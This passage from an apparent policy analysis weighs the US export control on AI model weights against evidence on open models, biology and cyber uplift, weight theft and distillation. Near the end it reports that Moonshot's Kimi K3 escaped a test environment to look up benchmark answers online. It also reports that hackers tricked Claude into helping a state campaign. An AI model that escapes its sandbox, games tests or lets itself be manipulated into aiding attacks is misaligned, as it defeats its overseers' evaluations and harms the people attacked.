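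Benchmarks may also have overstated R1's usefulness. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but their point is a reasonable warning against treating a lag in benchmark scores as a lag in usefulness.

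Kimi K3.1 Pro made it even harder to claim that open models were weaker. When Moonshot announced it in October 2026, it scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). The best open model had overtaken a leading company's closed model, though not the best closed model. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368 points to K3.1 Pro's 337. BIS's statement was still true, but open models were only about three months behind.

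More seriously, BIS compared open models with the best closed models of the day, although it feared a specific level of ability, the one it expected at 10^26 operations. Grok 4 was one of the first models trained above that threshold, and Kimi K2.5 roughly matched Grok 4 in January 2026, a year after the rule. Anyone could then download a model with about the level of general ability at which BIS had wanted to require a license, even though closed models had moved further ahead.

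Either the first models above 10^26 were less dangerous than BIS had predicted, or by early 2026 the exemption was letting a serious danger spread. Either would be a reason to review the control, and BIS had promised to keep monitoring open models for this kind of change. But by then the Commerce Department had been refusing to enforce the rule for eight months.

The short gap also limits how long a delay the control could have caused. If Fable 5.1 took more than 10^26 operations to train, then for about 64 days, until Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, Anthropic would have needed a licence to export its weights under the preamble's test. BIS's regulations allow up to 90 days to settle an ordinary licence application, so the control could have ended before BIS decided the first case. For chips, BIS had aimed for a delay of about 12 months.

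### Where the line would stand in December 2026

Under the control text, the threshold would have risen above 10^26 only if matching the best open model took more than 10^26 operations. The best open model in December 2026 was K3.1 Pro, so its own training operations are a natural starting point for estimating that number.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "3T-class", meaning it has roughly three trillion weights. Maier reports that its predecessor, K3, had 2.8 trillion weights in a mixture-of-experts design, and that K3.1 Pro adds substantially more reinforcement learning to the same base.

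Similar models suggest how many of its 2.8 trillion weights K3 uses for each token. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 used 3.2% and DeepSeek-V3 used 5.5%, which for K3 would be about 90 billion and 154 billion weights. Epoch's estimate for K2.5 implies about 30 trillion training tokens, and K3 might plausibly have had half or twice as many. The usual rule of six operations per active weight per token then gives the pre-training total. Later training could add anywhere from very little to as much again.

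| Assumptions about K3.1 Pro | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active weights | 90 billion | 90 billion | 154 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 30 trillion | 60 trillion |
| Added by later training | Almost nothing | 50% | 100% |
| Total operations | 8 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Effective line, with current methods | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Effective line, with January 2025 methods | 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^26 |

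K3.1 Pro exceeds 10^26 operations only in the high case, which combines every assumption that raises the total, and even then only slightly. The threshold would therefore most likely have stayed where BIS first set it. Better published methods would lower the total further. Moonshot has reported that one technique used in K3 matched a standard design with 20% less training computation.

The last row of the table uses another reading of Note 2. BIS wrote that the number of operations needed "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". This naturally means that the threshold never falls, but a developer could argue that improvements should not count at all. Officials would then have to estimate how many operations K3.1 Pro would have required with the methods of January 2025. If the operations needed for a given ability halve every eight months, as Epoch's researchers estimated, 23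 months of progress multiplies the total by about 7.3. This reading is strained, because BIS also told exporters to use the "most efficient" published methods and named no date for them. However, it would have brought the exclusion closer to what BIS promised in the preamble, with the threshold rising as open models improved.

Unpublished methods add further uncertainty. Publishing a model's weights does not reveal how to train them, and Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases included the full recipe for its training data. If Moonshot relied on unpublished methods, a developer using only public ones might need more operations than Moonshot did, perhaps more than 10^26.

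Distillation, which the White House accused Moonshot of, could have a similar effect. If matching K3.1 Pro required enough data from a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations to pass BIS's 10% test, M would also be above 10^26. Distillation usually works with far less data, so it probably would not have moved the threshold.

On the most likely estimate, xAI would still have needed a licence in December 2026 to send Grok 4's weights to a company in India, and could have expected BIS to refuse it. At the time, the same company could have downloaded K3.1 Pro, a much stronger open model.

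## Whether withholding weights limits catastrophic misuse

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed controls on closed weights, it expected models trained with 10^26 or more operations to make mass harm much easier. It also expected that keeping their weights from leaking would prevent some of that harm. The Commerce Department never enforced the control, so the record of later attacks can't show whether it would have worked. But events since January 2025 do show how much help people got from stronger models and how attackers got access to them.

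By December 2026, AI had made cyberattacks cheaper and faster. In biology, it greatly improved novices' performance on written tasks, but a large trial found no clear improvement in their laboratory work. In the documented cases, attackers used models through interfaces or downloaded open ones, and licensing closed weights affects neither kind of access.

### Help for novices in biology

The Bureau of Industry and Security expected AI to help laypeople "use scientific tools that previously required specialized skills". Early trials gave little support for this expectation. In January 2024, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. All of them could use the internet to answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and a random half could also use GPT-4. With GPT-4, the biologists' average accuracy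 was 0.88 points higher on a ten-point scale and the students' was 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

In a RAND study published the same month, small teams spent weeks planning a biological attack as an exercise. Graders found the plans of teams with a chatbot no more workable than those of teams with only the internet. Both studies predate any model known to have reached 10^26 training operations.

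Models then became much better at answering questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025 by researchers including the biosecurity group SecureBio, contains 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. The questions are close to the troubleshooting that worried BIS, but a high score does not prove that a novice could use the advice.

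Three later trials measured what people achieved with a model's help.

| Trial | Task | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon | Average score 25% | Average score 63% with Claude Opus 4 |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, early 2026 | Solve eight sets of written or computer-based biology problems | Baseline | 4.16 times as accurate |
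| Active Site, early 2026 | Complete a series of laboratory tasks related to making a virus | 6.6% finished | 5.2% finished |

Anthropic gave its participants models with the safeguards removed, roughly what a thief could produce from stolen weights. The groups were small, and each of the two scores had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, studied novices using ordinary models. Nearly 90% of those who had a model reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the safeguards.

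The research organisation Active Site ran the most realistic trial, in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without AI models, and the people judging the results did not know who had used the models. The percentages in the table correspond to the four of 77 people with models and the five of 76 without who finished the whole series. Nine successes were too few for the trial to detect a moderate effect on that outcome.

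The results for individual tasks were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the others, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Combining the tasks, Active Site estimated that AI made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have slightly hindered novices or helped them a lot.

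A small gain at each step can matter in a long procedure. If a novice must complete five independent steps and has a 50% chance at each, the chance of finishing is 0.5^5, or about 3%. If a model raises the chance at each step to 60%, the chance of finishing rises to 0.6^5, or about 8%. The 50% and 60% figures are invented, and Active Site saw no such effect in practice, but the calculation shows why a modest gain on single tasks is not very reassuring.

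The difference between the written and laboratory results suggests that hands-on skill was still a serious barrier in mid-2025. The evidence therefore supports BIS's forecast well on planning and knowledge but only weakly on physical work. The models of December 2026 are much stronger, so the laboratory trial may understate the help available now.

### Anthropic and OpenAI took precautions in 2025

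Both companies acted before they had proof of danger. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, its stricter safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give such help, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models, partly because of the planning trial.

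OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI treated the agent as having "High" biological capability, meaning that it might give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, but said it had no definitive evidence of this. OpenAI did the same for GPT-5 in August.

These decisions support BIS's timing more than its 10^26 threshold. Within seven months of the rule, two leading developers thought their newest models might be dangerous in the way BIS had predicted. But by Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 was probably below the threshold and Opus 4 may have been, so OpenAI was taking precautions over a model that 4E091 would probably not have covered.

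Anthropic's precautions included protecting the weights with what it described as more than 100 security controls. These included two-person approval for certain kinds of access and a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. BIS had prescribed a similar limit for foreign data centres. Anthropic adopted its limit voluntarily, including in the United States, where BIS's conditions did not apply. It did not aim to stop the most sophisticated state attackers, who were a large part of BIS's concern.

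### Cyberattacks became cheaper and faster

The evidence on hacking is stronger, because researchers can test a model on a simulated network without waiting for a novice to learn a manual skill. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models had solved a much harder simulation by December. The institute gave this network stronger defences and did not plant a way in. Both models solved it in every completed run, whereas OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

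AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results are closer to what someone might do with stolen weights than to what an ordinary customer could do.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has also reported "a marked rise" in real AI-assisted attacks since September, in its post of 24 November 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were using programs that direct an AI model through an attack and were designed for authorised security testing. The most prominent was Artex, which was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission. These programs work faster and search more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run.

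The NCSC found that the attackers had exploited only known kinds of weakness, and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The programs also produce conspicuous network activity, so defenders can detect them easily, at least until someone designs a less conspicuous one. BIS had predicted lower barriers, and an attack that takes less time, money and persistence fits that prediction even if an expert could always have carried it out.

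The size of the increase is uncertain. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned on 3 November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws being found. The later account does not necessarily contradict this, because a criminal who switches from older tools to AI adds to the number of AI-assisted attacks without adding to the total.

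The FBI's warning of 5 December described campaigns running since at least October against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement around the world. The tools automated every step from the first scan to the theft of data, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the FBI did not name any victims or attackers, though another federal agency had said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The warning is good evidence that such attacks were widespread, but outsiders can learn little from it about how much damage they did.

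Defenders use the same AI abilities. Horne said large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month. The fixes protect only organisations that install them. David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, expects AI to favour attackers in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature.

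BIS was less accurate about the scale of training at which this would happen. In an evaluation that Lawfare describes, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 was competitive with leading closed models on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting unknown flaws. If Epoch's estimate of its training compute is right, a model at about a seventeenth of the threshold was useful for hacking within about a year of the rule.

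### Four ways to get a strong model

An attacker can steal closed weights, misuse a model through an interface, download an open model, or train one. The value of a licence depends on how many dangerous people would have to steal closed weights rather than use another route.

| Route | What the attacker needs | What 4E091 would have changed | Who can still intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen closed weights | A way into a facility or a cooperative insider, and chips to run the model | Fewer foreign holders, and stricter security at foreign facilities | Almost nobody after the theft |
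| Misuse through an interface | An account, or access from a reseller | Nothing | The developer |
| Downloaded open weights | Chips of their own or rented ones, and some technical skill | Nothing | A cloud provider, if the attacker rents from one |
| Training or distillation | Many chips, expertise and data | Limits on moving closed weights afterwards, but not on training | Chip suppliers, and the developer of a model used as a teacher |

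### Stolen closed weights

No developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights, but thieves have taken related secrets. According to *The Record*, an FBI official told reporters before the 2025 rule that foreign actors were increasingly targeting American AI advances, including algorithms, data expertise, computing infrastructure and people. In 2023, a hacker read discussions on an internal OpenAI forum but did not reach the systems where the company kept its models, *The New York Times* later reported. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres for the benefit of China.

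Weaker models have leaked, and in the two best-known cases, someone with permission to hold the weights leaked them. In early 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week the weights were circulating online. The largest model had 65 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which implies about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold. In January 2024, an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked a compressed version of a Mistral model.

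These leaks are the best evidence for BIS's concern about diversion. A developer can guard its own servers well and still lose control of the weights when it gives a customer a copy. The presumption of denial would have reduced the number of customers with copies, and BIS's monitoring and vetting rules might have stopped a careless or disloyal employee at an approved company. But approved companies in the listed allies could still have received the weights without a licence application, so a leak like Mistral's could have happened under 4E091 if the facility's security had failed.

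### Misuse through an interface

Attackers have used closed models extensively without holding the weights. In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November, it disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work in that operation. The think tank FDD (2025) notes that the hackers tricked the model into helping, and that OpenAI and Microsoft had reported similar activity by states.

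Even a well-equipped state chose to misuse an American model through its interface, at least for this operation. The licensing requirement would have made no difference, since BIS deliberately left remote access outside it.

The case also supports BIS's reason for preferring remote access. Anthropic's safeguards failed to prevent the attacks but helped to end them. The company noticed the activity, spent about ten days mapping it, closed the accounts and warned the targets. It would have seen none of this activity if the group had been running stolen weights on its own servers.

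Criminal intermediaries reduce that advantage. The NCSC named "illegal API resellers" as one of two common sources of the models behind the recent attacks. A reseller can serve many customers through a changing set of accounts, which makes it harder for the developer to identify users or permanently block an attacker. Underground markets also sell access to leading models with their safeguards bypassed, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). In July 2026, an expert told Axios that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, because those required more expertise and computing power.

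### Downloaded open weights

By November, the NCSC listed "cheap, capable open models" as the other common source. It did not say what share of attacks used them, so its account does not show that hackers had abandoned closed models since July. Still, a licence for closed weights could not have stopped anyone from downloading the open models.

A comparison published in December shows the limits of a licence. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed about equally on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the institute's hardest network. The Commerce Department had barred all foreigners from using Mythos 5 and one other model in June 2026. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 145 days after Commerce sent that order.

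Nearly five months of warning helps a government that uses the time to repair important systems. AISI values the gap because it indicates when people will be able to use an ability without a closed developer's protections. But 4E091 would not have lengthened the gap, because it did not restrict Moonshot's right to publish.

There is less evidence about open models and biology. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology, as a determined attacker might. That version performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" level, and only slightly better than existing open models. Closed models apparently offered biological help then that open ones did not, so securing closed weights was more valuable.

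That advantage has probably shrunk. In April 2026, the open model Kimi K2.6 slightly outscored GPT-5 on Epoch's general index, eight months after OpenAI treated GPT-5 as a possible biological risk. The index does not test biology separately, but a government that considered GPT-5's weights too dangerous to export would have had good reason to test K2.6.

### Independent training and distillation

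Training a leading model from scratch is beyond almost any criminal or terrorist group. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reports that, in a 2025 forecast, the NCSC expected only "highly capable state actors" to have the resources to build their own offensive AI models. Everyone else would use models that others had made. The NCSC also thought it highly likely that AI tools would give more states and other groups the ability to break into computers by 2027.

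A state that can train its own model has less need to steal one, though theft could still save it a year and a lot of money. Chip controls affect a state's ability to train its own model much more than weight controls do, but they are hard to enforce. In July 2026, for example, the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

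Distillation lowers the cost of developing a capable model by training it on another model's outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models through more than 16 million exchanges with Claude from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account. It attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

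During such a campaign, the closed weights can stay on the developer's own servers, so a licence that controls where the file goes would not stop it. BIS's rule for counting a teacher model's training applied only when someone exported a closed student model. The developer can limit distillation by checking identities and looking for coordinated accounts, but it may not notice the campaign until the student has learned a good deal. The student also may not learn the teacher's refusals.

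### What the absence of a known theft can show

Supporters of the control can reasonably reply that the absence of a known theft may mean that security works, and security was part of what BIS wanted to require. BIS was also trying to prevent rare disasters, whereas the NCSC and the FBI were describing common attacks. A group trying to kill thousands of people might wait for the best tool rather than settle, as criminals usually do, for the cheapest one that is good enough.

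The period without a confirmed theft is also too short to be reassuring. Suppose five developers each held leading weights for four years, making 20 developer-years, and nobody stole any. If the yearly chance of theft were 14% for each developer, the chance of seeing no theft would be

0.86^20 ≈ 5%.

Even if the record is complete and shows no thefts, the yearly chance of a theft could therefore plausibly be 14%. If the public learned of only half of all thefts, it could plausibly be 28%. Many thefts might stay secret, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a foreign intelligence service has good reason to keep quiet.

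This reply defends the fear of theft against the evidence better than it supports the licence. Developers protected their weights during these years without an enforced export control, so the control cannot be credited with their security. BIS would also have had to show that the weights were at greater risk abroad than in the United States, and nobody has published that comparison.

The argument about rare disasters is stronger, but it applies only under narrow conditions. A closed model must have a dangerous ability that open models lack, and the safeguards on its interface must hold well enough that an attacker needs the weights. AISI found that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was shorter in 2026, but still some months. A stolen copy could do unusual harm during that gap, but afterwards an attacker could download something similar.

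The case for withholding weights may be stronger in biology, because one success could be catastrophic. It would also be stronger if interface safeguards worked better there. Scale AI's participants had little trouble getting information, which is evidence against that, though they were working on test problems and not trying to make a weapon.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking material

A developer can also make an open model less dangerous before publishing it. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training so that the open release would not add to the cyberattack capabilities of freely available models. Its previous model, K3, had attracted attention in August when it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

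Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test of how well models exploit real software flaws. Constantin reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, so the share of failed tasks doubled from 9.5% to 19%. The company achieved this reduction in capability without a licence or an order from any government. Unlike an API filter, the change is also present in every downloaded copy of the weights.

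The reduction was still small compared with the model's improvement over K3, which had solved 33.3% of the tasks. Without the cuts, the score would have risen 57.2 percentage points in one release. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. AISI made its comparison with Mythos 5 after the cuts, so the published model still matched one whose hacking ability had alarmed the US government five months earlier.

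The change may also be reversible. Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the company presumably could not remove what K3 had learned in pre-training. Someone with the weights could try to restore the missing skills with more training.

Removing dangerous material before training can protect a model for longer than removing it afterwards. In August 2025, researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and AISI filtered dangerous biological topics from the pre-training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted later training on up to 300 million tokens about those topics, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so the method offers less protection when a model can search the internet. It may also be harder to apply to hacking, since much of the knowledge needed to attack software is also needed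 to write and repair it.

Finally, each developer controls only its own models. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks on Moonshot's test, so an attacker who wanted the skills Moonshot had removed could recover about half of the lost performance by downloading V4.1-Flash instead.
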